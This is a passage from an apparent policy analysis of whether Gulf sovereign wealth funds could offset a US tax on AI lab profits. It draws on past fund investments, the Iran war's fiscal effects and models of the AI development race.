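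Abu Dhabi's strategic reasons for owning the company had weakened by then. ATIC had once talked of building a chip factory in Abu Dhabi. Asked about the idea in 2018, Caulfield said he did not think it was a high priority. He described the owner as a sovereign wealth fund mainly interested in growth, with $240 billion under management, up from $60 billion. A fund that accepts a low return for strategic reasons may care much less about those reasons a decade later.

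Mubadala kept GlobalFoundries while the company cut its research spending from $926 million in 2018 to $476 million in 2020. When GlobalFoundries listed its shares in 2021, it expected Mubadala to own 89.4 per cent afterwards. Mubadala sold $950 million of shares in May 2024, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on GlobalFoundries’ US$950 Million Secondary Offering of Ordinary Shares* (2024). Mubadala sold more in March and May 2026 but still owned 73 per cent.

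Mubadala had spent $22.4 billion and owned a large company as a result, though SemiAnalysis wrote in 2021 that the money was "lost". The roughly 400 million shares that Mubadala kept were worth about $35 billion at the price of the May 2026 sale, and the 2024 and 2026 sales raised about $4 billion, for a total of about $39 billion. If Mubadala had spent the whole $22.4 billion in 2012, for example, it would have earned about 4 per cent a year, well below the 10.3 per cent it reports across its whole portfolio over ten years.

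Even that return depended on a sudden rise in the share price. In March 2026 the price was about half what it was in May, and Mubadala's shares and the proceeds from its earlier sales were together probably worth less than it had spent. Abu Dhabi did better on shares in AMD itself, which Caulfield said had produced a huge return. A related Abu Dhabi company bought 58 million of them in 2009 for about $2.15 each, and AMD's price had reached $30 by 2018.

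Mubadala thus held an unprofitable company for many years and kept it even after it stopped trying to keep up with the leading companies. Similar patience from a lab's investors would do more to protect its share price than its pace of development. If Anthropic's shareholders kept their shares but would not pay for its next generation of data centres, Anthropic would slow down much as it would if they had sold.

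### SoftBank's Vision Fund

PIF and Mubadala were more careful with their next large technology investment, the Vision Fund. SoftBank, the Japanese company that now backs OpenAI, launched the fund in 2017 to buy stakes in fast-growing technology companies. PIF committed $45 billion and Mubadala $15 billion, together about 60 per cent of a fund that eventually reached nearly $100 billion.

The Financial Times reported in 2017 that outside investors in SoftBank's Vision Fund received about 62 per cent of their interest as *preferred units*, which paid a fixed 7 per cent a year and ranked ahead of ordinary equity. The rest was equity, which shared in the fund's profits and losses. SoftBank held only equity. PIF's preferred units would have paid almost $2 billion a year once its full $45 billion was invested.

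Suppose a fund has $40 billion of preferred units and $60 billion of equity, and its investments fall in value by 20 per cent, from $100 billion to $80 billion. Leaving aside the annual payments, the preferred units are still worth $40 billion, so the equity falls to $40 billion and its owners lose a third of their money. An investor with 62 per cent in preferred units and 38 per cent in equity loses only about 13 per cent. If the investments double in value instead, the equity owners gain 167 per cent and the investor who holds both gains 63 per cent.

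In the Vision Fund, the Gulf funds accepted a smaller gain in exchange for protection and income. They put very large sums into technology but wanted others to bear most of the risk. Ordinary shares in an AI lab offer no such protection, so the Vision Fund is weak evidence that PIF would put $45 billion into them.

The fund's investments soon ran into trouble. WeWork, an office-rental company valued at $47 billion in January 2019, abandoned its planned stock-market listing that September. SoftBank rescued it at a valuation of about $8 billion. The Vision Fund lost about $18 billion in the year to March 2020.

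PIF and Mubadala stayed in SoftBank's first Vision Fund, as their contracts required, but did not invest in the second. Mohammed bin Salman had told Bloomberg in October 2018 that PIF would put in a further $45 billion. Neither Gulf fund was on the list of expected investors that SoftBank published in July 2019, so their hesitation began before WeWork's listing failed. SoftBank ended up financing the second fund almost entirely by itself.

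Investors in a long-term fund can appear patient because they cannot easily withdraw their money. Whether they invest in the next fund is better evidence of patience, and a verbal promise from the crown prince turned out to be a poor predictor of that decision.

### Citigroup

ADIA's 2007 investment in Citigroup showed how little protection a high fixed return can give. The bank needed capital after heavy losses on American mortgages. That November ADIA agreed to invest $7.5 billion in securities that paid 11 per cent a year and would later convert into ordinary shares. Its total stake could not exceed 4.9 per cent, and it had no right to a board seat.

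The contract committed ADIA to buying those shares in stages between March 2010 and September 2011, at $31.83 to $37.24 each depending on the market. Citigroup's share price fell as low as about $1 in March 2009 and was around $4 a year later, but ADIA still had to pay at least $31.83 a share.

At that price, $7.5 billion bought about 236 million shares, worth roughly $940 million at $4 each. The annual payments totalled about $2.5 billion before the last securities converted. ADIA therefore recovered perhaps $3.4 billion of its $7.5 billion.

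In December 2009, before the first conversion, ADIA filed an arbitration claim accusing Citigroup of fraudulent misrepresentation. It asked to cancel the deal or receive more than $4 billion in damages. The arbitrators ruled for Citigroup in 2011, and American courts upheld the decision.

Like the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the Kuwait Investment Authority helped rescue Citigroup, investing $3 billion in January 2008. In 2009 it could exchange its securities for ordinary shares on much better terms than ADIA could. It sold its stake that December for $4.1 billion, a profit of $1.1 billion in less than two years. Neither fund behaved like an owner that would wait indefinitely, since Kuwait took a profit when it could and ADIA went to arbitration to get out of a loss.

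Citigroup did get its money when few others would provide it. Gulf funds may similarly finance a lab during a slump, but an 11 per cent coupon is expensive, and well above the 7 per cent that the Vision Fund paid on its preferred units.

### Research on state investors

Three cases are too few to show how state investors usually behave. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compared about 1,000 purchases of shares in listed companies by sovereign wealth funds from 1980 to 2012 with about 6,000 by private financial investors.

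Their method, an *event study*, measures how a share price moves when investors learn of a purchase. If a company's shares normally follow the market but rise 3 per cent on a day when the market rises 1 per cent, the extra 2 per cent is an *abnormal return*. This return is an estimate of how much other investors think the news has changed the company's value.

Share prices rose when sovereign funds invested, but by less than when comparable private investors did. The gap was larger when the fund took a board seat, or when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. The companies' sales growth and return on assets declined in the three years after the investment. Bortolotti and his colleagues concluded that political influence probably reduced the companies' value.

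The result only partly applies to the labs. No Gulf fund is known to have a board seat at OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX, so the influence that seems to do the most damage is largely missing. There is also no daily share price to react to a private funding round. The study measures what happened to the companies, so it cannot show whether the funds were willing to accept a lower return when they invested.

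*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) came closer to that question, examining 2,662 direct investments by 29 funds between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians involved in their management were more likely to invest at home. They also tended to buy into industries whose share prices were high relative to profits, and that ratio then tended to fall over the next year. Funds that used outside managers tended to buy into industries where the ratio was low, and it then tended to rise.

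When funds buy into industries at high prices that later fall, politicians may have accepted a low return for strategic reasons, or they may have followed fashion. The data cannot show which. The difference matters to a lab seeking money, because an investor that follows fashion will stop buying when AI becomes unpopular, while one with a strategic aim may continue.

In *Bilateral Political Relations and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment*, Knill, Lee and Mauck (2012) found that sovereign wealth funds tended to invest in countries with which their governments had weaker relations. Political relations affected whether a fund invested in a country more than how much it invested. The funds may have used some investments to improve relations, or they may have wanted to spread their money beyond close allies.

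All of this research predates the creation of MGX and Humain, and was done before PIF became a global investor. PIF and MGX are younger and more closely tied to government plans than funds such as ADIA, so averages from the earlier period may understate their political motives. Researchers can now repeat the event studies on labs, because Anthropic and SpaceX are listed companies.

### How the Iran war reaches the funds

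The war with Iran tests the funds more than a single bad investment would, because it reduces the income of the governments that own them. It has also lasted longer than many expected. Fortune (2026) reported that the United States and Iran announced an interim deal on 14 June 2026, after more than 100 days of war. The ceasefire collapsed in July. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Iran War Threatens the Economies of Trump's Gulf Allies* that American forces struck again on 30 August and Iran retaliated.

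Oil has become more expensive, which helps any government that can still export it. The price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose from about $73 a barrel when the war began to about $95 in late November, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Gulf's Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe*. At $95, a country that ships 77 per cent of its earlier volume earns as much from oil as before, while one that ships half earns about 35 per cent less.

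Saudi Arabia and Oman have routes that avoid the Strait of Hormuz and may eventually benefit from higher prices, but Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain have no such routes, according to DW's *No more big spenders* (2026). In mid-March the consultancy Oxford Economics predicted that the Gulf economies would together grow by 2.6 per cent in 2026, 1.8 percentage points below its earlier forecast. The World Bank later forecast regional growth of 1.3 per cent, down from 4.4 per cent in 2025, as The Times Kuwait reported.

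A government with less income can borrow, spend less, stop paying into its fund or withdraw money from it. It will also want to spend more on defence and repairs. Qatar's foreign ministry spokesman, Majed al-Ansari, said in March that the region would be "quite busy" rebuilding and strengthening its defences. Rachel Ziemba, a political-risk consultant, suggested that funds might also have to support businesses at home, such as empty hotels.

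Most Gulf funds could meet such demands for some time, but selling long-term investments quickly is costly. A fund is likely to cut new investments first, which would leave less money for labs raising capital. Karen Young, a researcher at Columbia University, expected funds to "take longer to make allocation decisions", Semafor reported. An investor that takes too long may miss a funding round that closes within weeks.

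### What the funds have done

In March at least three Gulf states were reviewing how their funds managed their foreign investments, according to The Circuit's *Gulf states review sovereign wealth funds amid Iran conflict*. They might delay some investments, reconsider sponsorships and sell assets. The story was based partly on an anonymous source quoted by the Financial Times. Tim Callen, a specialist in Gulf economies at the Arab Gulf States Institute, doubted that governments would review their American investments. He noted that Saudi Arabia could keep its promise to spend more in the United States by buying American weapons.

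The funds cut some of their less essential spending. PIF stopped funding LIV Golf, its rival to the PGA Tour, according to Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026). PIF's governor, Yasir al-Rumayyan, said the fund would not reduce its international commitments, although the war had added "more pressure to reposition some priorities", according to the Financial Times' *How the Iran war put billions of Gulf-backed dealmaking in doubt*.

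Gulf funds' total investment did not fall. The five biggest spenders among them invested almost $26 billion in March, April and May, a faster average pace than in the five years before the war (Hancock, 2026, *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict...*). Semafor reported that Gulf funds invested a record $53.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with almost half going to the United States and 17 per cent to China, the second-largest recipient.

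The first-half total is an imperfect measure of the war's effect because it includes January and February. The funds bought their xAI shares in January, and MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in mid-February, both before the first strikes. Large deals also take months to negotiate, so some of those signed in the spring reflect decisions made before the war.

MGX's part in Anthropic's May round is better evidence, because the war was then three months old. But Anthropic was a very attractive investment, with its valuation more than doubling in three months. War did not stop Abu Dhabi from buying a rising asset, but that is easier than supporting a falling one.

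The funds have responded to the war in different ways.

| Fund | Investment reported during 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | $15.2 billion by June, $26.2 billion by early October | Most active Gulf fund |
| PIF | About $8.5 billion from March to May | Cut some projects; turning further towards home |
| ADIA | About $4.9 billion from March to May | Two-thirds went to emerging markets |
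| QIA | About $2 billion less per quarter since March | Only one of the five largest spenders to slow |

Lower income is the most likely cause of Qatar's slowdown, since the country ships most of its gas exports through the strait. A single quarter can also look weak because a large deal closed a few weeks late. QIA still took part in Anthropic's May round and was reportedly planning a large order for SpaceX shares, so it may have protected its AI investments while cutting others.

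PIF's apparent turn away from rich countries is largely due to one purchase. Hancock reports that PIF invested $6.1 billion in emerging markets during those three months and $2.4 billion in developed ones. But about $6 billion of the emerging-market total paid for Moonton Technology, a Chinese game developer.

Saudi Arabia's shift towards domestic investment is more durable, and PIF planned it before the war. About 80 per cent of PIF's portfolio is now domestic, up from 76 per cent in 2023, and its strategy for the next five years concentrates on areas such as tourism, manufacturing and clean energy. Humain has kept looking abroad. In September it was preparing a large global venture capital fund and strengthening the defences of its data centres (Martin, 2026, *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*).

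Martin reports that Global SWF forecasts $136 billion of investment by the Gulf funds in 2026, which would make it their second-busiest year. The Financial Times puts the 2025 total at $126 billion. To reach the forecast, the funds would have to invest about $82 billion between July and December, about 50% more than in the first six months.

L'imad, PIF and QIA were seeking to contribute about $24 billion to help the American media company Paramount buy Warner Bros. Discovery, in a deal due to close between July and September. If Global SWF counts that money in the second half, it would be more than a quarter of the $82 billion. Spending this much on a film studio shows that the funds still have cash, but it leaves less for AI.

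Assessments from later in the year are more cautious. In September Weber, Sriram and colleagues (2026) wrote in *War in the Middle East & Rising Interest Rates Threaten the Funding* that falling oil exports threatened the money behind the AI build-out, although it "hasn't slowed much yet". By December the Council on Foreign Relations judged that the war was draining Gulf budgets and the Gulf was still financing American AI "on tighter terms". If so, labs may find that Gulf money becomes more expensive and comes with stricter conditions before the amount falls.

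### Selling shares during the war

Mubadala launched the first of its sales of GlobalFoundries shares on 11 March, less than two weeks after the war began. According to GlobalFoundries' *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), the sale would cut Mubadala's stake from about 81 to 77 per cent. It raised about $1.2 billion. The timing might make the sales look like an attempt to raise emergency cash.

In May Mubadala sold another 22 million GlobalFoundries shares for about $1.9 billion, at more than twice the March price, according to EnterpriseAM's *Mubadala capitalizes on US stock rally with USD 1.9 bn GlobalFoundries sale*. Cleary Gottlieb's *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares for $1.8 Billion* (2026) gives slightly lower proceeds. Mubadala would have received roughly $1.2 billion more for the shares it sold in March if it had waited until May.

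The war is probably not the main reason for either sale. Mubadala had already begun selling in 2024, and the two sales raised only a fifth of what it invested in the first half of 2026. EnterpriseAM interpreted the May sale as a way to profit from a rising market, and a Mubadala executive said the fund remained "highly committed" to the company's strategy. Selling some shares at a good price and reinvesting elsewhere is normal portfolio management, but it means a lab can't count on a Gulf shareholder to keep every share it buys.

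### Why outside investors make waiting harder

ADIA and QIA can keep an investment for as long as their governments do not need the money. Private funds that invest outsiders' money commonly last about ten years, with short extensions, after which the manager has to sell what remains and return the cash.

Suppose a fund could sell its shares in a lab for $15 billion in the fund's tenth year, or for $40 billion in its fourteenth. A state fund investing its own money can wait. A manager whose fund ends in the tenth year needs its investors' consent to continue, and some of them may need the cash. The manager could distribute the shares instead of selling them, but each investor would then decide separately whether to keep them.

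The manager also has to raise its next fund, often four or five years after the last one. Investors will judge it on the results so far, so a long period of losses is dangerous even if the investments eventually recover. MGX faces this pressure, unlike ADIA, because it manages outsiders' money alongside Abu Dhabi's. Even if its owners supported it through a bad period, an American pension fund could refuse to invest again.

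MGX may find it easier to keep investing during a short war than a fund that depends entirely on one government's budget, because it can draw on outside investors. Their commitments are normally binding, so a Canadian pension fund, for example, would still owe its share if Abu Dhabi's oil revenue fell. Once the manager has called all the committed money, however, it must persuade investors to commit more.

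Anthropic's listing will let MGX cash in its gain on any trading day, which it could not do while the lab was private, although existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for some months after a listing. Mubadala made its first large sale of GlobalFoundries shares less than three years after that company listed.

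## Whether Gulf money would cancel the effect of a tax on AI profits

A Gulf fund could replace investment that a tax had driven away only by putting new cash into a lab at a return that private investors had refused. It would need a reason to accept that return and enough spare money to make up for much of the lost investment.

### The condition for investing

An investor will put money into a lab whose profits are taxed if

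(1 − t)R + b ≥ h

Here R is the yearly return the investor expects before the tax, t is the tax rate, h is the hurdle rate and b is the yearly strategic benefit per dollar invested. For most private investors b is zero.

Suppose R is 18 per cent, and a private investor and a Gulf fund both have a hurdle rate of 14 per cent. A 30 per cent tax cuts the return to 12.6 per cent, so the private investor refuses. The Gulf fund invests only if its government values the strategic benefit at 1.4 percentage points a year or more. On a $10 billion stake, that is $140 million a year.

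| Strategic benefit | Yearly value on a $10 billion stake | Highest tax at which the fund invests |
|---|---|---|
| None, as for a private investor | $0 | 22% |
| 1.4 points | $140 million | 30% |
| 3 points | $300 million | 39% |
| 5 points | $500 million | 50% |

The return in this condition is best understood as the return on the lab's next large project, because its share price can adjust to the tax. If a 30 per cent tax reduced Anthropic's valuation by 30 per cent, new shareholders could expect about the same return as before. In May 2026 Anthropic sold 6.7 per cent of the company for $65 billion. At the lower valuation it would have had to sell 9.6 per cent to raise the same amount, and the existing shareholders would have borne the loss.

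The tax makes some projects not worth building, such as a data centre that returns 12.6 per cent after tax. A Gulf fund that pays extra for the lab's shares could make such a project worthwhile again for the other owners. Founders who badly want to win might build it anyway and accept a smaller share of the company.

The tax's effect also depends on the rules on deductions. If a lab could deduct the whole cost of a data centre at once, the government would in effect pay 30 per cent of the cost and take 30 per cent of the proceeds, so the return would stay at 18 per cent. But an immediate deduction is worth much less to a company with no profits to deduct it from. Ramzanali (2026) writes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. For now, a profits tax would affect them only by lowering what investors expect them to earn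 later.

### What the strategic benefit is worth

A reliable supply of advanced chips could easily be worth $140 million a year. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a six-month delay cost a 100-megawatt data centre $353 million. If a $10 billion stake brought the chips for one such site six months sooner, the gain would offset the fund's lower return for two and a half years. If it did the same for the full gigawatt at Stargate UAE, the gain would offset the lower return for about 25 years.

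But the strategic benefit includes only what buying the shares brings. The Emirati government can already import chips without a licence, and so can G42 until April 2027. Humain won approval for 35,000 chips before it invested in xAI. The UAE can also meet its matching commitment by paying for American data centres, without buying shares in a lab.

American protection would be worth far more than $140 million a year to a state that Iran has attacked. But Qatar got its security promise without a comparable AI deal, and there is no public evidence that Washington has offered protection in return for lab shares.

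The first purchase probably also brings more strategic benefit than later ones. MGX already owns shares in all three labs and can get meetings with their chief executives. Another $10 billion would make it a larger shareholder but would not give it much more access. The strategic benefit of buying more lab shares may therefore be well below 1.4 points at present, even if the whole relationship with American AI is worth much more than that to Abu Dhabi.

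However, a tax could raise the benefit of investing. If it left fewer buyers for a lab's shares, the remaining investors could ask for more, such as another data centre in Abu Dhabi or early access to new models.

The benefit also goes only to the state. If outside investors supplied 40 per cent of a $10 billion purchase by MGX, they would fall short of their hurdle rate by $56 million a year. Abu Dhabi would have to compensate them, perhaps by charging lower fees, or buy the shares with its own money.

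### How much investment the funds could replace

Martin reported a forecast that Gulf funds will invest $136 billion worldwide in 2026. Nearly half of their investment so far has gone to the United States. At that share, they would invest just under $68 billion there in 2026, spread across every kind of asset.

AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Dealroom figures cited by Ya Libnan. At that rate they would raise about $833 billion in a year, and the $68 billion that Gulf funds invest in America is 8 per cent of that. So if a tax reduced AI fundraising by more than 8 per cent, Gulf funds could not fill the gap even if they put all of that $68 billion into AI.

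Doubling the first-half figure probably overstates the year's total, because fundraising slowed in the summer. Companies of all kinds raised $510 billion of venture funding worldwide from January to June (Riley, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*, 2026), but only $170.9 billion in the third quarter (KPMG data in Financial News, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026). AI companies raised almost two-thirds of the third-quarter total (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026), or up to $114 billion. If the fourth quarter is similar, AI companies will raise about $645 billion in 2026, and $68 billion will be 10 to 11 per cent of that.

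US deals alone are a better comparison for the funds' American budget. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI accounted for 82.7 per cent of the $515.8 billion in US deals in the first nine months of the year, or about $427 billion. At that pace, the full-year total would be $570 billion, and $68 billion would be 12 per cent of it. Including the $156 billion that Anthropic and SpaceX raised in their stock-market listings would reduce this to about 9 per cent. The sources count deals differently, but they all give a limit of roughly a tenth.

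The Gulf's budget looks even smaller beside the spending of the large technology companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion, more than three times what Gulf funds are likely to invest in all American assets.

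If American AI companies raise $570 billion and these four technology companies spend $730 billion, $68 billion is about 5 per cent of the total. The total includes some money twice, because labs use part of what they raise to rent the technology companies' data centres. It also includes some capital spending unrelated to AI.

The funds could not realistically redirect the whole $68 billion, because some of it already goes to the labs and some is committed elsewhere. State-owned investors worldwide put $66 billion into AI and digital technology in 2025, according to The Star. Mubadala, QIA and the Kuwait Investment Authority supplied about $23 billion of that, so even doubling their investment would add only about $23 billion.

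The next table shows the resulting offset, which is the share of the lost investment that Gulf funds would replace. It assumes AI companies would have raised $600 billion without the tax.

| Extra Gulf money | Tax cuts funding by 5% ($30 billion) | By 10% ($60 billion) | By 20% ($120 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| $25 billion | 83% | 42% | 21% |
| $68 billion | All of it | All of it | 57% |

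Gulf funds could invest more by selling some of their existing assets. The largest funds together hold about $5 trillion, according to Semafor, so moving 5 per cent of that into AI labs would supply $250 billion. That is more than the combined total OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised in their four big rounds between January and May.

They could do this only once, though. Spread over five years, the investment would come to $50 billion a year and then stop. It would also tie a large part of each country's savings to a few companies whose share prices tend to rise and fall together. AGSI describes a growing domestic role for the funds, and spending at home will compete for the same money.

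Semafor also reports that the funds' assets may reach almost $18 trillion by 2050. That implies growth of about 5.5 per cent a year, or some $270 billion in the first year. Much of this growth would come from returns that the funds could reinvest, so their capacity to offset a permanent tax should increase. That capacity is much less certain to keep up with the labs' spending.

Gulf money goes further in data centres because the owners can borrow. If $68 billion covered 25 per cent of the cost, lenders could bring the total to $272 billion. But banks and bond buyers have no strategic reason to lend. If the tax made them doubt that a lab could pay its rent, they would ask for more equity or a higher interest rate, and each Gulf dollar would support less construction.

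### When Gulf money adds to the total

An investment by a Gulf fund does not increase a lab's spending if someone else would have bought the same shares. Suppose a tax leads private investors to withdraw $10 billion from a funding round, and MGX offers an extra $4 billion. If Amazon and a few pension funds would have supplied $3 billion of that without MGX, then MGX adds only $1 billion, and Gulf money offsets 10 per cent of the withdrawal instead of 40 per cent.

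This kind of displacement is probably common now. Investors ordered almost seven times as many shares as Anthropic sold in its November listing. Some will have asked for more than they wanted because they expected to receive only part of their order. Even so, a tax could have driven away many buyers without leaving Anthropic short of cash. Gulf funds would then have had little lost investment to replace.

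Gulf purchases would add more to total funding if the tax were heavy enough to leave shares unsold. Evidence that MGX is displacing other buyers today is therefore weak evidence that it would do so after a large tax.

Like Gulf governments, some companies have strategic reasons to finance labs. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of the $122 billion in funding that OpenAI announced in March 2026. Amazon wants to rent computing power to AI companies and Nvidia wants to sell the chips that provide it, so both might accept a lower return on OpenAI's shares. Each has probably invested far more in OpenAI than any Gulf fund has.

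However, a broad tax could weaken these companies. Ramzanali points out that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits from AI infrastructure and products, while the labs do not. A tax on all AI profits would therefore fall first on the companies that help finance the labs. If Amazon and Nvidia had promised a quarter less in March, OpenAI would have had to find another $20 billion. Apart from SoftBank, the remaining investors, including MGX, supplied only $12 billion in total.

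### What Washington could do

The US government, which would set the tax, also controls chip licences and CFIUS reviews. If Gulf money kept the labs racing, officials could discourage the investment by, for example, letting G42's import permission expire or telling Gulf governments that further purchases of lab shares would count against them.

CFIUS would be a weaker tool than it looks, because a fund can usually buy a small passive stake without a review. Officials would also have to argue that extra money for an American company is a security risk in itself.

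Congress and the president might also want different things. Congress writes tax law, while the president's officials run the licensing system and CFIUS. The Trump administration has encouraged Gulf investment and reportedly pressed the UAE to deliver on its pledges before approving chips. If Congress passed a tax, the administration could offer more chips in return for more investment, which would raise the strategic benefit of investing while the tax lowered the financial return.

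Senate rules could leave a similar gap. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. A party with a narrow majority could therefore tax AI profits but fail to restrict foreign investors.

The United States could still tax Gulf sovereign wealth funds, an option Fleischer considered in 2008. A yearly levy of 1.4 per cent on state-owned stakes in AI labs would cancel a strategic benefit of 1.4 percentage points. But the levy would also discourage Gulf investment that had nothing to do with the tax on AI profits.

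### Promised investment and data centres abroad

The UAE's matching commitment makes some Emirati investment insensitive to returns. If Abu Dhabi has to finance a gigawatt of American data centres to keep its chip supply, it will do so even at a mediocre return.

The UAE's 2025 investment commitment makes total investment steadier but does not offset the tax's effect, because the UAE has promised the same amount with or without the tax. That money cannot replace private investment that leaves in 2028 unless the UAE invests more than it promised. The commitment also covers data centres, so it gives Abu Dhabi no reason to buy extra lab shares.

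Labs can also use data centres abroad. An American company that did so would still owe a tax on its worldwide profits, but it would need to raise less from shareholders. At Stargate UAE, for example, G42 pays for the buildings and probably the chips, and a tax on OpenAI's profits would not directly reduce G42's earnings from the site.

Private landlords have the same advantage. If Congress taxed only the labs, investors of all kinds would have a reason to own data centres and rent them out instead of buying lab shares. Gulf funds could help finance this shift, but much of it would happen without them.

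Other taxes would give labs more reason to move their computing abroad. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity might lead companies to seek out the country with the lowest rate. A new lab could also set up outside the United States with Gulf backing and avoid the American profits tax entirely. MGX already works with Mistral in France.

Data centres in the Gulf would still need chips. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), local governments pay for and host the Gulf projects, while American companies often control the chips, cloud services and models. Washington would therefore keep considerable power over any AI race that moved to the Gulf, as long as American chips remained the best available.

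### How the tax would affect the race

Labs with less money may still race almost as hard. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research (making models more powerful). In the model, the first lab to build AI that is better than human scientists in every field has a better chance than its rivals of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

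In Gan's main scenario, each of the three labs puts half its computing power into capability research. The labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share at the level best for the three labs together, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast.

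The model leaves out taxes and investors, but its formula for arrival dates gives a rough idea of what a funding shortfall would do. If every lab had 10 per cent less computing power throughout and divided it as before, the 18 months would become about 18.6, or 19.3 with 20 per cent less. The delay is short because doubling the computing power used for research increases its speed by only about 40 per cent.

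If Gulf funds replaced half of a 10 per cent shortfall, the labs would arrive after 18.3 months instead of 18.6. This would cancel half the tax's effect on the race, or about nine days of delay. Real labs may depend more on computing power than Gan assumes, which would make both the delay and the funds' effect on it larger.

A tax could slow the labs far more by shrinking the prize for winning. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is half of the industry's final value, and the labs keep the other half whoever wins. When Gan reduces the prize to a quarter of the total, each lab cuts capability research from 50 to 8.4 per cent of its computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 49 per cent.

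An ordinary surtax would not have this effect, because it would take the same percentage of the prize as of everything else. A lab would still gain just as much from speeding up, relative to what it could lose. In Gan's model, a lab that paid a flat 30 per cent tax would choose the same speed as before. To reduce the prize from a half to a quarter of the total, the government would have to take two-thirds of the winner's extra profit and tax nothing else.

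That is close to an excess-profits tax. According to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), standard advice in tax theory is to tax only returns above the normal level where possible. Gulf funds could not undo such a tax's effect on the winner's prize, because buying new shares gives a lab more cash but does not restore the profit taken by the tax.

The prize matters less if AI is less dangerous than in the main scenario. Gan estimates that, on average, competition for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing, but only 44 per cent if full-speed development has a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The rest of the extra risk arises because each lab ignores most of the danger it creates for the others.

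Gulf money could also affect the race by reaching some labs and not others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race between two firms in which the trailing firm always races. The leader moves a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. An investor that helped the trailing firm catch up could therefore shorten the leader's pause.

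A lab without Gulf funding might also take more risks as it fell behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind led people to choose the unsafe option. MGX reduces this danger by backing OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it can't put new money into Google's lab in the same way.

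### The case that state money would defeat the tax

The AI race depends on a handful of labs, so Gulf funds would not have to replace the whole industry's lost funding. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $237 billion in four rounds from January to May 2026, and Anthropic raised another $107 billion in November from its listing and private share sale. If a tax had reduced this total by 10 per cent, the labs would have raised about $34 billion less, which is half of what the Gulf funds are likely to invest in the United States this year.

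Filling the gap would also be cheap for a government. At a 30 per cent tax, the funds would earn 1.4 percentage points less than their hurdle rate, or about $480 million a year on $34 billion. If they invested another $34 billion every year, the shortfall would reach $2.4 billion a year after five years. That would be about 0.13 per cent of the roughly $1.8 trillion that Abu Dhabi's three largest funds hold.

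The labs would be more willing to make concessions once other investors had left, and funds that invested in data centres could add borrowed money to their own. An administration that wanted both Gulf money and faster AI development might encourage the funds. On this account, the tax would barely slow the labs and would make them more dependent on foreign governments.

### The case that it would not

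A tax heavy enough to slow the labs would probably be too heavy for Gulf funds to offset. At a 40 per cent tax rate, the return in the earlier example falls to 10.8 per cent, so the strategic benefit would have to be worth 3.2 percentage points of return. Many more private investors would also leave. If the three labs lost 30 per cent of their funding, they would be $103 billion short, which is one and a half times the Gulf's whole American budget. Replacing that money would cost the funds $3.3 billion a year in forgone returns on the first year's purchases alone.

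The funds' behaviour gives little reason to expect such generosity. MGX bought lab shares while their value was rising quickly, and PIF and Mubadala stayed out of SoftBank's second Vision Fund. Abu Dhabi accepted poor returns at GlobalFoundries for years, but it owned that company and once hoped to bring chip manufacturing to the emirate, which gave it much more reason to accept them than a small stake in a lab would.

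The US government could also respond if Gulf funds kept investing. Gulf governments want chips and military protection from the United States, so they would hesitate to undermine the tax if the president supported it. They would have less reason to hesitate if the president opposed it.

Gulf funds could plausibly fill the gap left by a moderate tax, because they can afford the sums involved. But the gap would be small, other investors might fill it first, and Gan's formula suggests that it would hardly slow the labs even if nobody did. The Gulf offset is therefore likely to be largest under a moderate tax, when it would make the least difference to the labs.

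### Who would receive the profits

Suppose a lab makes a profit of $100 billion a year and pays a 30 per cent AI profits tax, leaving aside ordinary company tax. The US Treasury receives $30 billion whoever owns the lab, and the remaining $70 billion belongs to shareholders. If Gulf funds held 5 per cent of the lab instead of 2 per cent, their share of the $70 billion would rise from $1.4 billion to $3.5 billion.

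The Treasury could lose a little shareholder tax. If the Gulf funds replaced American individuals in the top tax bracket and the lab paid out all its profit, the Treasury would collect $500 million less each year on dividends. If they replaced pension funds, it would lose nothing.

Whether this is a good outcome depends on what the tax is for. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that lawmakers have begun arguing over which tax to adopt before deciding what they want it to do. A government that mainly wants revenue should welcome Gulf investment, because it keeps the taxed companies growing. A government that wants to slow the AI race would collect its $30 billion without slowing the race, and a larger share of the profit would go to Abu Dhabi, Doha and Riyadh.

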